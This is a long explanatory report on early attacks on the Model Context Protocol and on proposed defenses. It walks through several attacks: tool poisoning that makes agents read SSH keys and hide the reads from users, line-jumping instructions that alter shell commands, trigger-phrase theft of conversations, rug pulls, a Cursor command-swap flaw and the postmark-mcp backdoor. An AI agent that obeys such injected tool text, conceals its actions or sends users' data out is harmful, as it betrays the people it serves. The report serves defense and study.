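# The first attacks on the Model Context Protocol (April to May 2025) and why they were framed as a security problem

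## The Model Context Protocol and its trust rules in early 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in November 2024. Between 1 April and 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs, a small security company in Zurich, published three demonstrations of attacks on AI agents that used MCP. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.) The first attack hid instructions in a tool's description, the second took over an agent's connection to WhatsApp, and the third extracted material from private repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Each worked by placing text where a language model would read it, and none depended on a stolen password. The order of events in an MCP session and the duties that the specification placed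 on each party therefore matter a great deal.

### The parts, and who used them

An MCP connection links a server to a client. A server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a folder or sending a message. The client is the application the user works in, and it includes the language model that picks the tools. In an early commentary, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor as examples of clients. He also warns that "server" is easy to misread, because an MCP server is usually a program that users install and run on their own computer. On the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page, the application is the "host" and a "client" is the connector inside it that holds the link to one server, so an application with five servers runs five clients. From here on, this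 report follows most writers on security and uses "client" for the whole application.

One reason for a standard is that it reduces the number of connectors developers have to write. Ten applications and twenty services need up to two hundred connectors if developers write one for each pair, but thirty if every application and service supports the same protocol. MCP's design principles include making servers extremely easy to build and easy to combine. This helped MCP spread, and it also meant that a typical user might run several servers by different developers side by side.

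Anthropic launched the protocol on 25 November 2024 with a specification, development kits, support for local servers in Claude Desktop and a public repository of servers. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, it offered ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others. It named Block and Apollo as early adopters and said that coding-tool makers including Zed, Replit and Sourcegraph were working with the protocol. TechCrunch reported on 25 March 2025 that OpenAI, a direct competitor, was adopting the standard, according to Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. Invariant published its first attack a week later.

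### One session in order

Suppose that a user of Claude Desktop has installed a weather server and wants to know whether to take an umbrella in New York. The session starts before the question does. The application launches the server as a separate process on the user's machine and, as Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described the first release, exchanges messages with it in JSON-RPC, a plain format in which one program calls a named function of another. Client and server open with a handshake in which each declares the features it supports. (This was the procedure in early 2025; the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the handshake.)

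The client then sends the request `tools/list`. In the example on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024) page, the server replies with one tool that has three fields. The name is `get_weather`. The description states that the tool gets current weather information for a location. The schema defines the permitted input, here text containing a city name or zip code. An application with several servers repeats the request for each of them.

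Next the client copies the descriptions into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. In *Jumping the line*, the security firm Trail of Bits stresses that this happens when the client connects, before anyone has used a tool. If five servers are connected, the context contains the descriptions from all five before the user types anything. Willison observes that users do not normally see these descriptions.

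Now the user asks about the weather. The model outputs a structured request to call `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. The protocol's designers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can select and call one without the user naming it. A cautious client first shows the user the tool's name and the proposed input, then waits for approval. Some users skipped this step because the coding applications Cursor, Cline and Windsurf let them turn approval off, as Trail of Bits pointed out. Once the call goes through, the server runs its code and returns a result, in this example a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or requests another call.

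A server may also change its tools during a session. It can notify the client, which then requests the tool list again and receives the new descriptions.

Text written by outsiders therefore reaches the model at two points, in the tool descriptions when a server is connected and in the results after each call. The approval dialog appears between the two and lets the user judge a proposed action, but by then the descriptions may already have influenced the model's choice of that action.

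The architecture's design principles say that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host enforces that separation. The weather server therefore has no channel for fetching what a file server returned. But the host also gathers context from all its connections, and the model works on the combined text. The principle limits what a server can read, but not what it can write into the shared context.

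### Why text can act as a command

Programmers have long dealt with a related problem in ordinary software. Willison cites an example from the writer Elena Cross, in which a server's code builds an operating-system command by adding a message to the end. If an attacker writes a second command into the message, the operating system runs that too. Programmers routinely prevent this by escaping the message or passing it separately, so the system treats all of it as content. This works because a command language has an exact grammar that determines where the command stops and its data begins.

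A language model has no equivalent. It takes in the application's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and computes what should come next from the whole sequence. Developers mark the segments by origin and train models to give a user's words priority over text from a tool. This training only makes a model tend to do so, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes the tendency. A sentence in a weather report can still affect which file the agent opens next. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers acknowledge that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or calendar event. The industry threat list in Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*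 (2026) has a separate category for failures to distinguish input from instruction.

For example, a woman might ask her AI assistant to go through the morning's email and answer anything routine. One message from a stranger looks like an advertisement, but a line near the bottom tells the reader to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. A human secretary would find the line odd, but the assistant may forward the statement because the model processes the line as another instruction in the text.

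This is prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions placed in text it was only meant to read. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives through a message, a web page or a tool, as it does here. The attacker never has to use the assistant.

The mailbox example is also a case of the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that another party tricks into using it on that party's behalf. The stranger has no right to read the woman's mail, but the assistant does because she gave it access, and the stranger uses that access by writing to the assistant. The usual safeguards do not help much, because the mail provider receives a request from the correct account with valid credentials. Willison argued in April 2025 that anyone who combines tools that act for a user with exposure to untrusted text is in effect letting attackers use those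 tools. He added that developers had known of prompt injection for more than two and a half years and still had no convincing remedy.

Willison states explicitly that this weakness exists wherever a model has both tools and untrusted input, so MCP did not create it. MCP made the combination easier to set up, since a user could now connect a private mailbox to a stranger's server by editing a settings file.

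### What the specification required on 1 April 2025

The specification had two revisions, each named by date, when Invariant's first report appeared. The first, 2024-11-05, was the launch text, and the second, 2025-03-26, was six days old. Both follow a convention from internet standards in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The words have this force only in capitals, which affects several of the safety rules.

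The first revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) already treats tools as dangerous. Its overview page equates them with arbitrary code execution. Under the principles listed there, hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. These principles are in lower case, while the page on tools uses formal, capitalized keywords but is weaker. For trust, safety and security, it states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model has, signal when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations.

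That page also sets different rules for servers and clients. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, and keep logs. This division is odd if the server may be hostile, because an attacker who wrote the server can ignore its requirements, and the page only recommends safeguards for the client, the one side that could protect the user from such a server.

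The core of the November revision did not include authentication or authorization, which establish who is connecting and what they may do. The Model Context Protocol (2024) project said it was considering how to add them, and in the meantime left clients and servers to negotiate their own methods.

The March revision filled that gap. Its official list of changes begins with an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Kintone MCP Server* (r3-yamauchi, 2025) includes a copy of the complete text, which makes this framework optional. The framework applies to servers reached over the web, while a server running on the user's own machine should take its credentials from that machine's environment. Even a full implementation would not have stopped the mailbox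 attack, because OAuth controls whether a program may connect, and the stranger's email reached an assistant that already had access to the mailbox.

The second relevant change was the addition of tool annotations, optional labels that a server can use to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. A client could use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The 2026 blog post that recounts the exchange calls the outcome a compromise. Every annotation counts as a hint, clients treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.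 If a server supplies no annotations, the default assumption is that the tool can alter and destroy things and has contact with the outside world.

The specification revision of 26 March 2025, which introduced annotations, also added the warning most relevant to Invariant's first attack. According to the tool safety section of its overview, "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations should be considered untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server. The November overview has no such warning. Less than a week after the March revision, Invariant showed what a malicious description could do.

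The warning's scope is debatable. Read broadly, "descriptions of tool behavior" includes the plain-language description that every client passes to the model. But the "should" is in lower case, and the only example given is annotations. The March page on tools does contain a capitalised rule, that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless the server is trusted, but the rule does not mention the description field, which the same page defines as a human-readable account of what the tool does. A developer who followed only the capitalised words would have been careful with an annotation such as "read-only" but would have had no instruction about the description, the part routinely sent to the model.

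### Enforcement by the client

Both revisions include the same statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is true because a protocol of this kind defines the form of the messages that pass between two programs. It does not control what happens inside the client, including whether a dialog appears, what the dialog contains and what the model does with a description. Anthropic therefore asked implementers to build consent and access controls into their own applications, and this request is also a SHOULD.

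One of the decisions left to client developers was which servers to trust, and the rule that descriptions are untrusted makes an exception for trusted servers. According to the maintainers' 2026 post, most clients in practice treat installation itself as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. If so, the exception covers every server the user has installed, including any malicious one.

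Clients could also choose how much to show. The recommended interface makes clear which tools are available and displays the inputs of a call, but a client could do both without showing the tool descriptions, so its users would approve tools by name. Eight days after Invariant's first report, Willison advised developers to treat the SHOULDs as if they were MUSTs. The maintainers have not made that change for the human in the loop, which is still a SHOULD in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

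## Tool poisoning: hidden instructions in a tool's description

In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer gave the name "tool poisoning" to indirect prompt injection through a tool's description. They called it a critical vulnerability in MCP and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and the automation service Zapier among the providers open to it. Their experiments covered only Cursor, in two set-ups. In the first, the agent handed the user's private files to a poisoned tool, and in the second, a poisoned tool diverted email that the agent sent through a different server.

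### The adding tool

For the first experiment, Beurer-Kellner built a small server that offered a single tool, `add`. The tool took two numbers and a third input, a piece of text called `sidenote`. Its code returned the sum and did not use the text. The code contained no command to open a file or contact another machine, so a programmer who checked it for either would have found nothing wrong.

The attack was entirely in the description. The first line accurately described the tool as adding two numbers, and a block marked as important followed. The block instructed the model to read Cursor's MCP configuration file before using the tool and pass the contents as `sidenote`, falsely claiming that the tool would not work otherwise. This file typically holds the credentials for the user's other MCP servers, which for a Zapier user can give access to a whole workflow platform. The block also told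 the model to read and pass on the user's private SSH key, the file that proves their identity when they log in to remote machines. To hide this, the model was to give the user a detailed explanation of the mathematics of addition while reading the files, and not mention the files because doing so might cause upset.

Cursor's agent followed these instructions. At each step the model, the user and the server had different information.

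| Step | In the model's context | On the user's screen | At the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor connects to the server | The full description, including the hidden block, and the tool's three inputs | The existence of a tool called `add` | A request for the tool list |
| The user asks for a sum | The question, added after the description | The user's own question | Nothing |
| The agent reads the files | The contents of the files | The agent's activity and its explanation | Nothing |
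| Cursor asks for approval | The proposed call, with the file contents in `sidenote` | The tool's name, without the file contents | Nothing |
| The user approves | The sum | The correct answer | Two numbers and the contents of the files |

The user approved the call after seeing little more than the tool's name. Cursor's dialog had an extended view, but it also left out the full input, so the SSH key never appeared. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show a call's inputs to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (the theft or leak of data to outsiders). Because this was only advice, Cursor could ask for confirmation without showing what the user needed to judge the call. Invariant's screenshot of the session shows the agent reading the configuration file one step earlier, and a user watching its steps closely would have had a better chance of stopping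 the attack there.

Beurer-Kellner also described the experiment on his own website, with one difference from the company's report. The tool description reproduced there contains a request for the public SSH key, which people share freely, but his commentary and the company's report refer to the private key. Every version also includes the configuration file, and the theft of that file alone would be serious.

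Neither account names the model Cursor was running or gives the number of attempts. The experiment shows that the attack can work, and later studies measured how often it succeeds. On 6 April Invariant Labs published the poisoned server's code in a public repository, *MCP Tool Poisoning Experiments* (2025), so anyone could repeat the test.

Two of the company's broader claims need some qualification. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer wrote that the attack works on any client that fails to check or display descriptions. This is a reasonable inference from how clients assemble a model's context, but they demonstrated the attack only on Cursor. Trail of Bits provided evidence from another client, Claude Desktop, three weeks later. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer also wrote that MCP's security model assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but the specification had warned about untrusted descriptions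 in March, and its November 2025 revision kept the warning. The misplaced trust lay mainly with client developers, who passed descriptions to the model without checking them or showing them to the user.

### Three conditions, and the remedies for each

The theft depended on three conditions. The user did not see the instructions, the model acted on them, and the tool had an argument that could carry the stolen data to the server. Removing any one of these conditions makes the attack much harder, and the remedies that Invariant and others proposed differ in which one they remove.

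Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's first recommendation is that clients display descriptions in full and mark, for example by color, which parts reach the model. The user, or a company's security reviewer, could then reject a bad tool. However, the text on the screen may still differ from the text in the model's context. Many programmers work in terminals, text windows that respond to control codes, and an attacker can use those codes to clear the screen or make words invisible. Trail of Bits includes this trick in its list of MCP attacks. Its protective program, mcp-context-protector, sits between the client and a server and replaces the codes with visible placeholders. The model also processes the same description whether or not a person has read it. A user with five servers might have dozens of descriptions, and few people would read them all.

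It is harder to stop the model from acting on the text. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, a 2026 paper on malicious MCP servers, says the protocol implicitly trusts tool descriptions and often treats them as user instructions. Beurer-Kellner attributes the behavior to the model treating the combined descriptions as part of its standing instructions.

One response is to filter descriptions before they enter the prompt. Microsoft (2026) recommends using its Prompt Shields filter to scan them for imperative language "that does not belong in a documentation field". Such filtering is difficult because some imperative language does belong there. A legitimate description may need to state which date format to use or which other tool to call first, and an attacker can present an instruction to steal data as a similar technical requirement, as Invariant did.

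Programmers argued over the same difficulty in April 2025 in a Hacker News thread titled *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*. A commenter called wat10000 wanted an ironclad distinction between the user's orders and text from outside. Beurer-Kellner replied that this would be incompatible with what people expect of agents. An agent asked to install a software library must read the library's documentation and carry out the steps it finds there. In wat10000's view, those steps are only information about how to reach the user's goal, so the agent should disregard a request in the documentation to upload the user's Bitcoin wallets, because it does not serve that goal. This is a good account of how an agent ought to behave, but it relies on the judgment of the model, which the attacker is trying to mislead.

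Beurer-Kellner's most far-reaching proposal would avoid that judgment. Future protocols might use structured fields to define what a tool can do and rely less on free prose, leaving less text for the model to mistake for an order. He suggested this as a direction and did not offer a design. The drawback is that models currently choose between tools by reading their prose descriptions.

The argument that carries the data is easier to control, because a client can inspect a call before sending it. The simplest measure is a dialog that shows the complete input, which would have exposed the SSH key in Cursor. But Invariant pointed out that an attacker can also instruct the model to encode the data first, so that the user would see only a string of meaningless characters. Automatic checks at least do not depend on the user's attention.

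Microsoft's example, based on techniques it credits to Invariant, shows where such a check would operate. A finance team's agent has access to a database of approved suppliers, to email, and to an outside service that verifies bank details. The service's developer has updated its description to include a hidden instruction for the agent to summarize the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its call as an extra parameter, supposedly for fraud detection. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the invoices and sends the summary, the service returns a plausible "validated" response, and the analyst sees nothing unusual. The agent has permission to take each of these actions. Microsoft would intervene at the call, with rules that inspect the parameters and block sensitive data, and with human approval for access to financial records. Microsoft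 sells the products that apply these rules, and an encoded summary might get past some of the rules.

Invariant also had a commercial interest, since its report recommended stricter control over data moving between servers and named the company's own products as a way to get it. A rule limited to traffic between servers would have missed the theft in the first experiment, because the files came from the user's disk through Cursor's own file access. The rule would have to cover everything the agent can read. The report also recommended pinning, which removes none of the three conditions. Pinning detects changes made after approval, so it would not catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

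### Descriptions that act before any call

Invariant's adding tool received the files because the agent called it. On 21 April 2025, Trail of Bits published an attack that works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. The firm named this "line jumping" because the instructions take effect when the client connects to the server, before the user is asked to approve a call.

The test description was for a tool that supposedly reports on the user's computer. It contained a false claim that the computer ran an obscure operating system, nearly identical to Linux, on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a working Linux command that gives every account on the machine read and write access to the user's home directory. The description included a made-up, harmless explanation for each part of the command and an instruction not to mention the command to the user. It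 also listed two sets of example questions. The model had to call the tool for one set. For the other, which included ordinary requests such as how much disk space was free, it had to add the prefix even without calling the tool.

Trail of Bits reported that the clients and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. The firm did not report how many trials it ran. The result still supports Invariant's claim that the problem is widespread, because it comes from a separate team and includes a client made by the protocol's developer.

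The damage in this attack happens on the user's machine, through a command tool that the user has reason to trust, so the attack doesn't need a tool argument to carry data out. The specification says hosts must obtain consent before invoking a tool, but this doesn't protect against the malicious tool, which is never invoked. The host needs consent only when the agent proposes a command through the trusted tool.

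A dialog that displays every input would show that whole command, including the prefix. Trail of Bits doubted that this would protect many users. People tend to consult an assistant about tasks at the edge of their own expertise, so they are badly placed to notice a harmful addition to a command they could not have written themselves. The firm calls this outcome "human-as-the-rubber-stamp". In Invariant's experiment, the user approved a call because the dialog showed too little, which a better dialog would address. Here a better dialog would help much less, because the user could see the whole command and still approve it because it looked normal.

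In the post, Trail of Bits also suggests other uses for the method, such as copying code that a user shares with a legitimate tool, planting weaknesses in the code a model writes, or suppressing security warnings. The post does not include demonstrations of these uses.

Two days later, Trail of Bits published *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*. The post described a malicious tool presented as a spellchecker that also verified regulatory compliance. Instructions in its description told the model that, once the words "thank you" appeared, it should send the tool the entire conversation before replying, including the output of other tools. A user who thanked the assistant in an ordinary chat would thus trigger the transfer of that conversation to the attacker's server.

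The spellchecker is in some ways a better disguise than the adding tool, because it has an obvious reason to receive text, while a text input on an adding tool looks odd to anyone who inspects it. The attack also does not need access to the user's files, because the private material is already in the model's context. On Hacker News, the commenter AlexCoventry had proposed running agents inside an isolated virtual machine that holds no secrets. That would protect a user's SSH key from the adding tool, but not a contract or password the user had pasted into the conversation.

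Trail of Bits argued that a sophisticated attacker would prefer this method to running commands on the victim's computer. Running commands is easy to detect, and the computer may be an isolated container with nothing worth taking. Getting a malicious server into users' hands can also be slow and expensive, and a single researcher who notices the intrusion can waste all of that work. For comparison, the firm cited the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, which the attacker inserted piece by piece over nearly two years. A trigger phrase reduces the number of suspicious calls, and a well-chosen trigger also selects the most valuable conversations. Instead of a thank-you, the trigger could be a number in the format of a bank account, or a string that resembles a secret key to Amazon's cloud service.

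The reasoning is plausible, but the post offers little evidence for it. It gives the malicious description in full but does not name the clients that followed it or report how often they did. Its examples of bank employees and government officials as victims are hypothetical.

A trigger hides the attack from someone who only tries out the tool. For example, a tester who checks the spelling of a few sentences without thanking the assistant may see nothing wrong. But the whole instruction is in the description from the moment of connection, where a reader can see it. Trail of Bits therefore advised users to review all descriptions before allowing them into a model's context and to scan them automatically. It also recommended setting up alerts for new or changed tools, disconnecting unused servers, and avoiding automatic approval of commands.

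### Whether the attack crosses a security boundary

Not all programmers thought that Invariant had found anything new. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter called anaisbetts wrote that none of the attacks crossed a privilege boundary, meaning that none gave a program rights it did not already have. An MCP server runs under the user's account, so it can read the SSH key itself without tricking a model into doing so. On this view, poisoning is a roundabout way of doing what any malicious program can do directly. The same complaint would apply to JavaScript packages from npm and to extensions for the editor VS Code.

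This is correct for most local servers. The developer blog den.dev also distinguishes local from remote servers and notes that most users run the local kind under their own account. In a case from later in 2025, such an attacker needed neither the model nor a poisoned description. The email company Postmark warned its customers about an npm package that impersonated it. The package's author built up trust over fifteen versions, then released a sixteenth whose code secretly sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server.

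The objection also holds for Invariant's first experiment as Beurer-Kellner ran it. By his own account, he configured Cursor to load a small local server. Unless he had restricted it, that server could have opened both files without the model's help. His account contradicts a commenter called wanderingbort, who told anaisbetts that Invariant's server was not running locally, and PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool*, an entry in a catalog of attacks on AI systems, which describes the tool as remote.

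The rest of wanderingbort's reply does not depend on this detail. A remote server runs on somebody else's computer and cannot read the user's disk, but it can obtain the user's SSH key if the agent reads the file and includes it in a call. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the agent as the deputy. A commenter called jstanley wrote that someone who gives an assistant access to a key, and separately connects a weather company's tool, may not realize that the weather company can now get the key. Invariant's attack would probably have worked from a remote server too, since a remote server sends its descriptions to the client in the same `tools/list` reply as a local one.

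Another participant, TeMPOraL, believed that the protocol was never meant for servers that third parties host as a service, and that people should not use it that way. By April 2025 this view already conflicted with both practice and the specification. Zapier was reporting millions of requests through its hosted endpoints, and the March revision had added an authorization framework for servers reached over the web. Microsoft's finance example also depends on a third-party service, which verifies bank details. That service has no rights to the company's invoices, but the agent's query runs with the analyst's permissions, and the hidden instruction makes the agent use those permissions for the service's benefit.

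Attackers have since prepared both kinds of server. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar Security found on GitHub. On 10 August 2026, one account submitted 23 proposed changes to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of them added a remote MCP server to a project's configuration. After a few ordinary calls, that server returned descriptions with instructions to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials and to hide the search from the user. A remote server can get such files only through the agent, so the reply to the objection holds for these seventeen. Four others pointed the client to a hidden Python script on the user's own machine. The objection applies to those four, because a script that runs there has the user's rights. The remaining two were submissions to directories or listings. When Pillar Security reviewed the proposals,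 none had been merged through GitHub's usual mechanism, so the campaign is evidence of attempted theft, not successful theft.

A user can run a local server in a container such as Docker, which limits what the server can reach on the machine. A commenter called neomantra noted with approval that the examples for Claude do this. A containerized server without access to the user's home directory is in much the same position as a remote one, because it can obtain the SSH key only if an agent outside the container fetches it.

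A poisoned description may help even a local server that runs without restrictions. The protocol does not give any server the whole conversation. A program might be able to recover it from the client's files, but the spellchecker attack gets the model to send it. Poisoning also leaves less evidence in the code. The adding tool's function returns the sum of two numbers, and the instructions to steal are in the tool's description, which many reviewers would take for documentation.

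## Rug pulls: tools that change after the user has approved them

A user who reads every tool description before connecting a server has checked only the text the server returned at the time. In its notice of 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for a malicious server changing a tool's description after the client has approved it. Invariant explained the danger in the notice and demonstrated it within days, using a tool that changed on its second launch.

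### Why one approval does not cover later versions

MCP allows tools to change by design. A client requests the tool list each time it connects, and the server can return a different list each time. A draft of MCP's official page on tools states that the set of tools may change over time. Honest developers rely on this when they correct a description or add a tool.

A server can notify the client software when its tools change, but this offers little protection against a hostile server. The client can fetch the new tool list without involving the user, and an attacker can skip the notification and return the altered text the next time the application starts.

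Clients often tie a user's approval to the tool's name. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for adding signatures to tool definitions, explains that the user is not asked to approve a changed tool again if its name and version label stay the same and the client does not check for changes in the description or input schema. In its example, a user installs and approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". The provider later modifies the tool to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the matching files, but still labels it version 1.0.

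Approving each call separately does not solve this, because a dialog that shows little more than the tool's name, as Cursor's did, looks the same before and after a rug pull.

Invariant wrote only that "some clients" asked for approval at installation, and it did not describe how each client handled later changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. That is a sweeping claim about many products, but it agrees with the account in *ETDI* from nine months earlier.

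Invariant compared rug pulls to a known problem with the Python Package Index, the public collection from which Python programmers install other people's code. An attacker can publish a harmless package there and later add harmful code, which reaches the package's users as an update. The comparison fits local MCP servers well, because users often install them as packages. Remote servers are harder to monitor, because the operator can edit a tool's description on the server and every client receives the new text at its next connection, without anyone installing anything.

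Besides a tool's description, an attacker can change the command that launches a server or the server's code. Invariant's definition of a rug pull covers only changed descriptions, while *MCP-38* also includes changed code, a redirected network address and a compromised software dependency. The remote server in the campaign Pillar Security found fits even Invariant's narrower definition, because its descriptions became malicious during use.

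### A changed command: the Cursor flaw

A local server starts when the client runs a command from a settings file. In *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu of the security company Check Point found that in July 2025 Cursor still tied its approval of that command to a name. The title is the flaw's number in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

Cursor lets a project carry its own MCP settings, so colleagues who share the project's files also share its servers. Each entry has a name, a command and the command's arguments. When someone opens the project, Cursor reads the entries and asks the user to approve any it has not seen before.

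The attacker first adds an entry whose command does something harmless, such as printing a word. A colleague opens the project and accepts the request. The attacker then replaces the command but keeps the entry's name. When the colleague next synchronizes the project or reopens Cursor, the new command runs without a prompt. The Check Point researchers used a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. It restarted every time the victim opened the project.

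The client runs the command itself, without involving a language model, so a model that refused every injected instruction would not have prevented this attack.

*Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (CVE Program, 2025) rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. The attacker needs permission to change the shared project or some way to write files on the victim's computer. Someone with that permission could also plant harmful code in the project, so the flaw gives an insider less new power than the score might suggest. But planted code normally has no effect until a colleague runs it, while the altered command ran as soon as the colleague opened the project. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in an assessment attached to the entry on 4 August 2025.

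Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw. According to the researchers' tests, any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new request for approval.

The correction protects only the settings entry. Many entries launch a package by name without specifying an exact version, so the launcher may run a newer release. The program can then change while the entry stays the same.

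### Changed code: postmark-mcp

The npm package postmark-mcp, which impersonated Postmark, shows how a tool's behavior can change while its interface stays the same. Koi Security, which reported the package in September 2025, found that its author had copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, where Postmark had not published its server. A single line added in version 1.0.16 produced the blind copies, and Koi found no other change in that version.

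Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of a later release, 1.0.18, from which we can infer what a client received. The `sendEmail` tool had no general description, only short notes on its inputs, such as the recipient's address and the subject. The server's code added the blind copy, which was not an input, after the model made the call. The result returned to the model reported success and named only the intended recipient.

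A user could therefore have read all the text the server sent, inspected the complete input of every call, and still missed the theft. The version numbers would not have helped either, because in the release that npm listed as 1.0.18, the code identified the server to clients as version 1.0.0 and the package's information file gave 1.0.14.

Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but Snyk's code listing includes a second sending tool, for emails based on templates, that has no blind copy. Koi also described a pattern in which a tool works as expected for months before it becomes malicious, but Snyk's timeline puts the first release on 15 September 2025 and the last on 17 September. The harmless versions therefore lasted two days at most, and much of users' trust in the package probably came from Postmark's name.

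The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 in total. These figures are compatible if nearly all the downloads fell within about a week. Koi guessed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, and from this estimated that 300 organizations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It called this a "guestimate". It counted each active download as a separate organization, although one developer can download a package several times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeated the estimate of 300 organizations but gave the number of downloads as 15,000, 20% of which would be 3,000.

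The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. Deletion stopped new installations, but the copies already on users' machines kept working.

Snyk classed the case as a backdoor in code, not an attack on the AI part of the system. Koi blamed MCP, which it said had no built-in security model. Snyk's description fits the mechanism better, because the added line would have worked in any program that sends email. Using an agent still made the theft harder to notice, since an agent may send many messages that nobody looks at.

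### How pinning works

Invariant's remedy for rug pulls was pinning, which means recording a fingerprint of what the user approved and refusing anything that no longer matches it. The fingerprint is usually a hash, a short string computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one.

Suppose a weather server offers a tool with the description "Returns a three-day forecast for a city." The user reads and approves it, and the client stores a hash of the description beside the tool's name. A month later, the server's operator adds a sentence to the description, telling the model to put the user's latest email in the city field. When the client next connects, it computes the hash again. The new hash does not match the stored one, so the client blocks the tool and asks the user to review it.

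The client has to make this comparison before the description enters the model's context. The line-jumping attack by Trail of Bits took effect at connection, so a warning at the first tool call would come too late. The fingerprint must also cover all the text the model receives. If it covered only the main description, an attacker could put the new sentence in the note that explains the city field.

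A hash reveals that something changed but not what, so the client also has to keep the old text to show the user the difference.

Invariant recommended pinning both the tool descriptions and the version of the server. These protect against different changes.

| What the attacker does | Fingerprint of the descriptive text | Fixed package version |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a description on a remote server | Detects the change | No effect, because the user has no package |
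| Publishes a package with a new description | Detects the change | Keeps the user on the old release |
| Publishes a package with new code and the same text | Misses the change | Keeps the user on the old release |
| Changes the code on a remote server | Misses the change | No effect |
| Replaces the launch command in the settings | Too late, because the command has already run | No effect |
| Writes a malicious description from the start | Accepts it as the approved text | No effect |

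Pinning the version would have protected someone who had installed postmark-mcp 1.0.15, but not someone who first installed the package after 1.0.16 appeared. Pinning also has to cover the packages that a server depends on. *MCP-38* lists a case in which one of these becomes malicious although the server's author has done nothing wrong.

A remote server's code is the hardest to cover, since the client cannot inspect a program on another company's computer. *ETDI* suggests signed tool definitions, which would let a client confirm who issued a definition and that nobody else had altered it. Signatures could expose an impersonator if the client knew which key belonged to the real company. They would help much less against a legitimate provider who turns malicious, because that provider could sign the new definition or change the code without changing the definition.

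### Two programs that pin descriptions

Ten days after its first notice, Invariant released a free scanner called MCP-Scan (Invariant Labs, *Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). With one command, it finds the settings files of the user's MCP clients, connects to the servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. It searches the descriptions for hidden instructions, partly on the user's machine and partly through Invariant's online service. It also stores hashes of the tools so that a later scan can detect changes.

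MCP-Scan ran only when the user called it. If a server changed its description on Monday and the user scanned on Friday, the agent could work with the new text in between. Scans also used a separate connection from the agent's, so a hostile server could try to recognize a scan and return harmless text. By July 2025 MCP-Scan also had a proxy mode, which checked traffic between client and server while the agent worked, but the user had to start it as a separate process.

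The scanner sent tool names and descriptions to Invariant, which collected data on how descriptions changed over time. Invariant said it did not store the contents or results of tool calls. A company with confidential internal tools might still object, because a description can reveal what a tool does and which systems it reaches.

Trail of Bits designed its program mcp-context-protector to run permanently between client and server. The client launches it instead of the server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) justifies this design on the grounds that a scan of the first installed version cannot detect an attack that arrives in a later update. Scanning the code of every update would take a lot of work, since users can install servers through any package manager.

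The program uses a rule called trust on first use, which means it checks later configurations against the first one the user approves. It blocks a new server, and keeps its descriptions from the model, until the user has reviewed the server's text on the command line. If a tool's description or parameters later change, the program blocks that tool, and if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

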